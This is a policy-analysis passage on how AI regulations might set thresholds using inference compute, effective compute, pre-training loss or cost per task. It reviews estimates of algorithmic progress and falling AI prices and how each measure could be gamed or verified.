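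### No legal threshold for inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked order and the UK's non-statutory code, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. The review doesn't cover the American state laws, but their definitions of a frontier model also count only training. Ord's later report qualifies the finding for Europe, where the code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to account for inference compute. A covered developer must therefore consider heavy use when assessing a model's risks, but heavy use doesn't push a model over the threshold.

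Ansari also lists 20 ways to govern inference, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but they aren't ready for regulators, because Ansari rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. The ratings cover services from major commercial providers, so they are of little use for judging models that people run on their own computers. Identity checks are also harder for inference. A cloud company can identify a customer that rents thousands of chips for months, but inference arrives as a stream of small requests, and inspecting them intrudes on users' privacy.

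### A weighted sum of logarithms

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a single measure that includes both kinds of computation:

combined score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They call it "straightforward, albeit imperfect". Taking logarithms solves the problem in the example above, where there were too few inference operations to affect a simple sum. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying inference by 100 adds the same amount to the score whatever the starting amount.

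Ellis-Mohr and colleagues do not say what a and b should be. If a is 1 and b is 0.7, the measure matches Ord's rule of thumb. The next table applies it to the model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Scores are converted back into equivalent training compute, and the baseline is one 1,000-token answer.

| Attempts per question | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
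| 10 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 9.0 × 10^27 |

All three values of b lie within Ord's range. At 100 attempts, the model is below the American threshold if b is 0.5 and well above it if b is 0.7. An agency would have to choose the weight from benchmark results, and a developer could always point to a task on which its model gains less.

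The formula also puts no limit on the credit for inference. With b at 0.7, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP counts as equivalent to one trained with 10^26 after about 500,000 attempts, although its real performance would almost certainly have levelled off long before then. An agency could cap the credit at two or three orders of magnitude, but the right cap depends on the task and changes as developers find better ways to use long reasoning.

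Choosing the inference budget is just as difficult. Total inference across all users mostly measures a model's popularity. Inference per request is a better measure of capability, but Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that it also rises when models take on larger tasks. A model that writes a whole program uses more tokens than one that answers a question, even if it uses no more compute per line. The budget would have to be set relative to a standard set of tasks.

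### Declaring the budget in advance

Ord's main objection is that a threshold including inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Users choose how much inference to buy after release, so a developer cannot know before training whether the law will cover its model, and the measure fails one of the basic tests of a legal unit.

A developer could instead declare its own largest planned use. The developer decides how long its product may reason, how many attempts the most expensive subscription allows and how much inference its own researchers will use. The law could classify the model by the largest of these budgets and require an update before the developer exceeds it. New York's amended law (on the New York State Senate's site) is a precedent because it applies to developers according to the training compute they have used or intend to use.

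This reply works best for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can enforce the limit it declared. If it publishes the parameters, anyone with enough chips can exceed the limit. A regulator would also have trouble checking the declaration. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, US and UK regimes already rely on companies to report their own training compute, with no independent technical check. Inference would be harder to verify, because the company that rents out the chips can see how long they ran but not how many attempts went into each answer.

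Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models and lowering it to about 10^24 for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. This simpler rule needs no weights or declared budget, and developers would know in advance which threshold applied. But training for long reasoning is now standard among leading models, so the lower threshold would apply to almost all of them.

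## Effective compute

Extra inference and better training methods both make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Effective compute is meant to account for the better training methods. It is the amount of compute that an older reference method would have needed to train an equally good model.

### Defining the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale. Suppose the old method reaches some level of performance with C operations, and the new method reaches the same level with C/f(C). The gain at C is then f(C). A method here means everything about training except the amount of computation, including the model's design, the rule for adjusting the parameters, and the balance between model size and amount of data.

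If a developer uses the new method to train a model with D operations, the model's effective compute is the value of C for which

C ÷ f(C) = D

When the gain is the same at every scale, C is just f × D, the simple product of training FLOP and algorithmic efficiency.

That shortcut fails when the gain depends on scale. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in the old method's compute.

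| Old method needs | Gain | New method needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16 | 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP |

A model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP by the new method has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, an eightfold gain. A regulator who had tested the method only on small models would have found a twofold gain and estimated the model's effective compute at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the true figure.

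### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Few researchers train a large model with an outdated method just to test it, so most compare models that developers have already released. They choose a level of performance and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Gundlach and colleagues report that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019.

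The usual estimate for language models is that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance falls about 3-fold a year. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed halved every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain over the period. With updated data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Ho, gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Ho also accepts a serious criticism from the economist Parker Whitfill that the 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If they did not, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

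Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used newer models, from 2023 to 2025, to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given average score on ten benchmarks fell. For each score, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The estimated rates for individual scores ranged from 2× to about 30,000× per year, with a median of 16×. A weighted mean, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was 57×, which the title rounds up to 60×.

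One reader objected that a method with such scattered results cannot be reliable, and attributed the scatter to two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the mean fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is less sensitive to these outliers. The method also tends to select erroneous entries, because a model easily becomes a record holder if someone underestimates its compute. An early version of the analysis gave rates of around 200 until Scher corrected a few such entries. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×.

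A comparison of two models gives a similar impression. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve roughly 40-fold a year. The newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, which raises its scores, but the two models already performed similarly before post-training.

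The two approaches differ partly because Ho and colleagues compared models after pre-training alone, while Scher compared finished models at their highest reasoning setting. Scher's result therefore includes gains from post-training and more inference compute, although the compute figures mostly leave out post-training.

Scher also counted distilled models. DistilBERT, an early example in the Epoch AI essay, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of its teacher's training compute. Scher's method counts this as a more than 30-fold gain in compute efficiency, although nobody could have trained DistilBERT with so little compute without the teacher. Scher calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier, where a developer has no better model to copy. Strictly defined, effective compute covers only frontier progress. If the largest model so far took 10^25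 FLOP, distillation can reproduce it with less compute, but it cannot produce a better model from another 10^25 FLOP.

A regulator needs the catch-up rate to keep capability at the threshold constant, since a low-compute copy of a dangerous model is about as dangerous as the original. The frontier rate is the one to use for forecasting how capable next year's best model will be.

Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10× a year for algorithmic progress across all training, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Progress of several times a year seems likely, but nothing in this literature supports a more exact figure, let alone one that a statute could apply automatically.

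### Old and new methods side by side

If training became 10 times more efficient each year, it would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. One explanation is that better training data produced most of the gain. Another is that a few changes in method help large models far more than small ones.

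Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation by training models with old and new methods. They began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the design behind almost all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | Gain from the newer version |
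|---|---|
| Where the model rescales its internal numbers | 1.87 |
| Rule for updating the parameters | 1.67 |
| Way of representing word order | 1.44 |
| Function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Schedule for the size of each update | under 1.05 |

These gains do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once, the measured gain was 1.33, while multiplying the separately measured gains gave 3.55. Removing one new part from a system built around it exaggerates the part's contribution. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

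They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. At this small scale, the modern Transformer's total gain over the LSTM was a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised it to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

The next experiment looked at how the gain changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted each to the equation

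loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. A tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 14% of the LSTM's loss above 1.9 and 19% of the Transformer's.

Setting the two losses equal gives the gain. It grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The measured gain also rises, from 7.9 at a remaining loss of 3.4 to 29 at a remaining loss of 2.5. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so those smaller improvements give roughly the same gain in large models as in small ones.

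The second change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase parameters and data equally, a recipe known as Chinchilla after their model. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute saved by switching to the Chinchilla recipe. The gain is a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the scale of a notable model in 2023. It rises to 46 at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 130 at the American threshold of 10^26. The last two figures are extrapolations, but they show how much the gain from a single change can vary with scale.

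The table below shows how the gains combine when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The last column gives each change's share of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added.

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 recipe to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

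Two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Ho and colleagues' total is 6.5 times as large, and better data may explain much of the gap.

The total is much less certain than the split. Gundlach and colleagues ran the final experiments in three days on eight chips, then extrapolated the results across several orders of magnitude of compute. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the fit to the measured data at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still explained most of it in every case. The study also covers methods only up to 2023 and includes no experiments on data. According to Epoch AI's essay, data better explains the most recent progress, since models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little.

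### The choice of reference

Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the measured efficiency gain for the same models depends on the baseline. The models are a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with an LSTM, the gain grows by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the gain stays at about twofold.

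Measuring effective compute is an index-number problem. A price index depends on the basket of goods in its base year, and Griliches got different answers for the quality of cars depending on whether he valued improvements at 1950 or 1960 prices. Effective compute similarly depends on the choice of a base method, a scale and a performance test. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10^26 FLOP, for example, so using one as the base requires extrapolating its performance.

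Statisticians deal with old baskets by updating them often and chaining the results. Chaining is risky for effective compute because gains that researchers measure separately do not multiply, as the comparison of 3.55 with 1.33 showed. Gains can also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10^25 FLOP. Each figure would be correct at its own scale but could not be used at the other.

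The choice of reference matters less if a law sticks to one. On any single test, a model that scores higher has more effective compute whichever reference is used, so changing the reference changes the figures but not the models' ranking. A legislature could therefore fix a reference and set a threshold to match. But an agency could set the wrong threshold if it took a growth rate from one reference and applied it to another. If it lowered a raw FLOP threshold for three years to offset efficiency growth of 63% a year, while the only real advance over ordinary Transformers was a single doubling of efficiency, it would divide the threshold by 4.3 when it should have divided by two.

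The same caution applies to the study's headline rate. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the gain grew about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, but the training runs behind it also grew about fourfold a year, and larger runs get larger gains. So the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance may not have fallen that fast.

Changing the test is more serious because it can change the ranking of models. A model trained mostly on code might have more effective compute than a rival when tested on programming but less when tested on biology. A regulator worried about weapons would therefore need a test of abilities relevant to weapons.

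### How far a threshold would have to fall

To keep capability at the threshold constant, an agency would have to divide the threshold each year by the gain in efficiency. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and converts the result into dollars at the A100 prices assumed for SB 1047.

| Gain per year | Threshold after three years | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $8 million |
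| 10 times | 10^23 FLOP | $220,000 |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | $54,000 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | $1,000 |

Even the slowest rate lowers the threshold below the current European one, and the fastest lowers it to an amount of compute that a student could afford. The first and last rows differ by a factor of 8,000, far more than the tenfold difference between European and American law.

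An agency could not dismiss the row for 10 times a year, and at that rate the threshold already falls to the level at which European law merely presumes that a model is general-purpose. Few people would defend the last row as a forecast, because Scher's data cover only about two and a half years and some of the scores had only two or three record holders. The fastest rates also depend on copying better models, which works only up to the level of the best model available.

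In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) draws a gloomier conclusion from the same range of estimates. Barnett considers an international agreement that bans training above a set amount of compute. As methods improve, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring ever smaller groups of chips. The agreement would fail altogether if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict research into better methods. This would be far more intrusive than any reporting duty, and hard to verify.

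If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a ban on large training runs would itself make a compute threshold lose meaning more slowly. Developers could not use methods that help only at large scale, and would have trouble discovering them, because such methods can look unimpressive in small tests. A reporting threshold would not have this effect, because developers could still train models as large as they like.

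### From scaling buffers to risk reports

Anthropic tried to use scaling as a guide in its own safety policy. The first version, from September 2023, required the company to evaluate its models every three months and to establish through its tests a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin between the tested model and a dangerous one (Anthropic, 2026).

The buffer did not work well. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months because the shorter interval encouraged rushed tests. A March 2025 version of its policy still used effective compute in another way, with a threshold for models that could cause a "dramatic acceleration in the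 rate of effective scaling".

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as the newest on 2 December. Under this version, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy does not tie either of these main reports to an amount of raw or effective compute.

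Effective compute remains in a footnote, which uses it to illustrate what doubling the speed of AI progress would mean. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times better efficiency, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the speed fits two such years of progress into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. An agency that set a limit on the pace of progress would need to be equally explicit, because a reader could easily take "twice as fast" to mean either.

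Whether a company has met this threshold is also open to dispute. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the available evidence that the company had already crossed it.

Anthropic knows its own methods, compute and test results better than any regulator could, so its difficulty with the sixfold buffer is strong evidence against writing a similar margin into law. The company had to both measure the gain in effective compute and predict which dangerous abilities it would bring.

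### Checking a secret method

A cloud company can roughly confirm how many operations a customer ran, but not the customer's compute-equivalent gain, which depends on training methods that developers guard closely. A law based on effective compute would therefore reward developers for understating how good their methods are.

Inspectors could be given access to information that companies keep from the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation group, extensive access. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed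 evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A government inspector with similar access could check a claimed gain. But to measure a gain that depends on scale, the inspector would have to train models at several sizes by both methods, which takes skilled staff and a good deal of compute.

With a public reference model, an agency could measure effective compute without seeing a company's training method. The agency would publish a complete training recipe, train a series of models with it and record their scores. Suppose these models score 40, 50 and 60 points on a test at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. If a company's model scores 70 on the same test, its effective compute is 10^25 FLOP, assuming the pattern continues. If the company used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, its gain over the public recipe is fivefold.

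This is the best reply to the secrecy objection, but it loses much of the appeal of a compute threshold. The score is available only after training, and a developer could train its model to do well or badly on the test. The agency would in effect have run a capability test and then expressed the result in FLOP. The conversion helps compare models over time, but it adds no information about danger beyond the test result. A developer could estimate its gain in advance from small models, but if the gain grows with scale, the estimate will be too low, as it was for the regulator in the first example.

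OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published their models' loss, a measure of performance that could be used in such a comparison. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the pre-training loss of the company's models and argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure. He wants them to agree on limits that nobody crosses until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

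The OpenAI data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated with a colleague that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The curve alone doesn't show how much of the change came from larger training runs rather than better methods or data. To work that out, an outsider would need OpenAI's training totals and a reference method scored on the same text. That text comes from OpenAI's codebase, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

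Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 60 on a passage, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 30, their losses per token are 3 and 2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. A regulator could also measure loss on a private collection of text, so that no developer could train on it. The measure would still leave out reinforcement learning.

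## Cost per task

Cost per task is the money needed for an AI system to complete one specified task to a specified standard, much as Nordhaus measured the price of light rather than of lamps. Unlike effective compute, it excludes training.

### Defining the task and the cost

A task has to be narrow enough to repeat and to mark. "Write software" is too vague, but "correct this fault so that these 40 tests pass" would do. The standard has to state how good the result must be and how often the system must achieve it. A system that usually fails can still be useful if someone can pick out its successes. In that case

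cost per success = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose one system costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time, while another costs 2 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. If checking is free, each success costs an average of 4 cents with the first system and 2.2 cents with the second. If a person has to spend a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, the averages rise to $4.04 and $1.13, almost all of it for checking.

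The cost of a task also depends on who pays. A customer pays the provider's price, while a developer that runs its own model pays only for chips, electricity and staff. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek priced its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens in early 2025, 96% less than the $15 OpenAI charged for o1. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power and not cost. The gap alone does not prove this, because R1 may have been cheaper to run or DeepSeek may have sold it at a loss. An agency that knows only the price of a task therefore does not know how much the provider spends to perform it.

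### Cheap tokens and expensive answers

Providers usually charge by the token, with one price for the text a customer sends and another for the text the model writes:

cost of an answer = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and customers pay for this text as output even when they cannot see it. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same competition problem about the odds of winning a lottery, and both solved it.

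| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Output tokens, including reasoning | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Cost of the output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

Gemini 3 Flash cost about a fifth as much per output token but generated twelve times as many tokens, so its answer cost about two and a half times as much.

Such reversals are common. Chen and colleagues ran eight models on nine benchmarks and compared every pair of models on each one. In 22% of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemini 3 Flash cost six times as much to run as GPT-5.2, although its listed price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's. When Chen and colleagues excluded the charge for reasoning tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

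The ranking of models by cost also depends on the task. GPT-5.2 was cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems, at $6.19 against $9.45, but more expensive on a test of factual recall, at $68.70 against $41.20. Cost varies even when the same model answers the same question repeatedly, with some runs using up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens as others. A regulator would therefore have to run each task many times and average the results. It would also have to count failures, because these totals include the cost of wrong answers.

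### The price of a fixed score

Most studies of falling AI prices track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance. In 2025 Epoch AI did this with price per token on six benchmarks, using the record scores set by successive models as the levels. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, with a median of 50.

The rates at the top of that range come from short periods. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, and it rests on four models released within seven months of 2024. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens in that time, or about 60-fold, which was extrapolated to 900-fold for a full year. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated from the first and last prices or from a line fitted to all the record-setting prices. The price of matching GPT-4's score on the same test fell from $37.50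 in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 27-fold a year, but the fitted line gives 40-fold.

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because their price per token is misleading. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) could include them in *The Price of Progress* because they multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a whole benchmark. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then used a regression to separate the effect of time on cost from the effect of score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute the difference between their rates and Epoch AI's to counting tokens, studying a later period and including many more models. Their estimate for programming is much less certain than the others because it rests on 19 models.

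Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), written with Emberson for Epoch AI, gives the fullest estimate. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and allows for different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. The cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates this with a score of 75% on GPQA-Diamond. Reaching that score cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later, a 725-fold fall. That is much faster than average, because costs fall most quickly soon after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because a company can charge a premium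 for a new ability until competitors catch up.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens, cheapest model at a fixed score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark, most cost-effective models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Emberson | A benchmark question, cheapest route to a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
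| Zhu | Tokens, all benchmarked models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Tracking the cheapest model makes sense for a regulator worried about misuse, because an attacker needs only one model. But the lowest cost may come from a model that its developer tuned to the benchmark, and it can be far below what most buyers pay. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the most cost-effective, their estimated rates fell by almost half.

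All of these tasks are also test questions, which are easy to mark. One reader of Roodman and Bye commented that real work includes retries, software around the model and a person who approves the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. In the earlier example, where checking a result costs one dollar, the total barely changes if AI costs fall 13-fold while the reviewer's wage stays the same.

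Although old abilities get cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A system may therefore be able to do something dangerous well before it can do so cheaply.

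Falling prices also reflect both technical progress and competition. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues pointed out that competition stops lowering prices once they reach cost, whereas technical progress can continue. To separate the two, they used models with published parameters, which any company can run, so no company can charge much more than cost for long. *The Price of Progress* applies the same method and removes the effect of cheaper chips, leaving an improvement of about threefold a year from better methods.

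### Zhu's index of the whole market

Zhu measures price and quality across the whole market, as a statistical agency would, not just for the cheapest offerings. The November 2026 version of the study uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Zhu recovered most of the prices from archived web pages.

A hedonic index needs a measure of quality, and no single benchmark covers all these models. Zhu therefore estimated one capability number per model from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing:

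ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = sharpness × (capability − difficulty) + error

Each benchmark has a difficulty and a sharpness, which is how well it separates strong models from weak ones. GPQA-Diamond fixes the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a sharpness of 1. Models with capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 should score 50%, 73% and 88% on it, respectively. Because the benchmarks overlap, two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

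From January 2025 to July 2026, price per token fell about 7% a year on matched-model indexes, which compare prices for the same models over time. It fell about 40% a year on the hedonic index, which adjusts for quality, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Matched-model indexes missed most of the decline, as they had with Intel's chips, because improvements arrived in new models.

The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in logs. Over the same period the models on sale became more capable, and at the going price of capability that improvement was worth 0.58 a year. Subtracting this from the 0.07 rise gives the fall of 0.51. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

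Because the index is so sensitive to new arrivals, a change in which models the data cover can look like a change in price. The first version of the study reported a fall of 0.73 a year, using data up to August 2026. Zhu took prices from live web pages only for August, and those pages listed many models missing from the archive. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median change was zero. The data in the November version therefore end in July.

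That version also withdraws an earlier result on cost per task. Zhu calculated this cost by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. Three versions of the index gave a fall of 0.48 a year and rises of 0.31 and 0.79, all with intervals that include zero. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the report by Roodman and Emberson. Zhu's result is therefore not evidence against their 13-fold rate, but nobody has yet established how fast the cost of a task is falling across the whole market.

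### Same ranking, different distances

Ten of the benchmarks link older models to newer ones on Zhu's scale. A model trained on a benchmark's questions will score higher on that benchmark than its general ability would predict. One possible sign of this is a benchmark that behaves differently for models released in different years. Zhu could test nine of the ten benchmarks for this sign, and six showed it. This is consistent with leaked questions, though models from different years also differ in other ways.

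Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But the price index changed a lot under two of Zhu's three methods for handling uncertainty in the capability numbers.

| Treatment of uncertainty in capability | Annual log fall, all ten benchmarks | Annual log fall, six removed |
|---|---|---|
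| Draw many plausible values for each model | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Pull uncertain values towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Treat each estimate as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The bottom row shows why. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.7 times as much when all ten benchmarks were included, but only 1.6 times as much without the six. The index treats each improvement as a price cut equal to what the market charges for that much extra capability, so a smaller premium means a smaller cut. In the top row, which uses the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the change is small enough that it could be due to chance.

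A regulator can have the same problem without calculating a price index. Suppose that three successive models score 1, 2 and 3 on one capability scale, and 1, 2 and 2.2 on another. Both scales put the models in the same order, so a law that covers the most capable model on the market would cover the same model on either scale. But a law that covers any model at least one unit better than its predecessor would cover the third model only on the first scale.

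Any rule that adjusts to a measured rate of progress also depends on distances. If an agency set a limit of $1,000 and lowered it each year by the index in the bottom row, after three years the limit would be about $70 with all ten benchmarks and $320 without the six suspect ones. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer depended on distances in the same way. Good agreement about which models are best would not have settled any of these cases.

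### A limit on the cost of a listed task

A threshold based on cost per task can avoid this problem if it uses a separate pass mark for each task instead of a general scale of capability. The best version would cover any system that completes a task on an official list for less than a stated sum. The list might include dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended test network, or economically important ones, such as a week of a programmer's work.

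A cost-per-task threshold should depend on what the task costs without AI. If a company can hire a programmer for $2,000 a week, a system that does the same work for $1,000 could change the labour market. The comparison is harder for a dangerous task, because few experts would help an attacker at any price. A system that costs more than an expert's normal fee could still give an attacker help they couldn't otherwise get.

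A threshold based on cost per task would keep its meaning better than one based on a count of operations. A system that completes a given task for under $1,000 has the same ability whether its developer used 10^26 operations or 10^24, and whether the ability came from training, better methods or long reasoning. Developers could not avoid the threshold by moving work from training to inference, since the measurement includes the cost of inference.

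Outsiders could also check some of the results without seeing a company's records, by buying access and running the tasks themselves. They would need the company's cooperation to run dangerous tasks with the safeguards switched off, or to test a model the company uses only internally.

**Subsidised prices.** Suppose the limit is $1,000, checking an attempt costs $10, and one attempt in five succeeds. The table compares three systems, using both the provider's price and the market cost of the computation.

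| System | Price per attempt | Computation per attempt | Cost per success, by price | Cost per success, by computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profit margin | $150 | $60 | $800 | $350 |
| Sold at a loss | $150 | $450 | $800 | $2,300 |
| Price raised to avoid the law | $200 | $60 | $1,050 | $350 |

The law should use either the price or the cost of computation, whichever is lower. If it used price alone, the third provider could escape the law by charging a third more for the same system. If it used the cost of computation alone, it would miss the second provider, whose system an attacker can use for $800 as long as the subsidy lasts. The law would still have to define the price, because providers offer bulk discounts and temporary deals. Zhu found one model on sale at three different prices at launch.

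Subsidies can make technical progress look faster than it is when someone measures it by prices. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye, suspected that AI prices would show a much slower decline if they included the losses that investors have covered. If he is right, that is a good reason to doubt a forecast based on the 13-fold rate, but people can still buy access at today's low prices.

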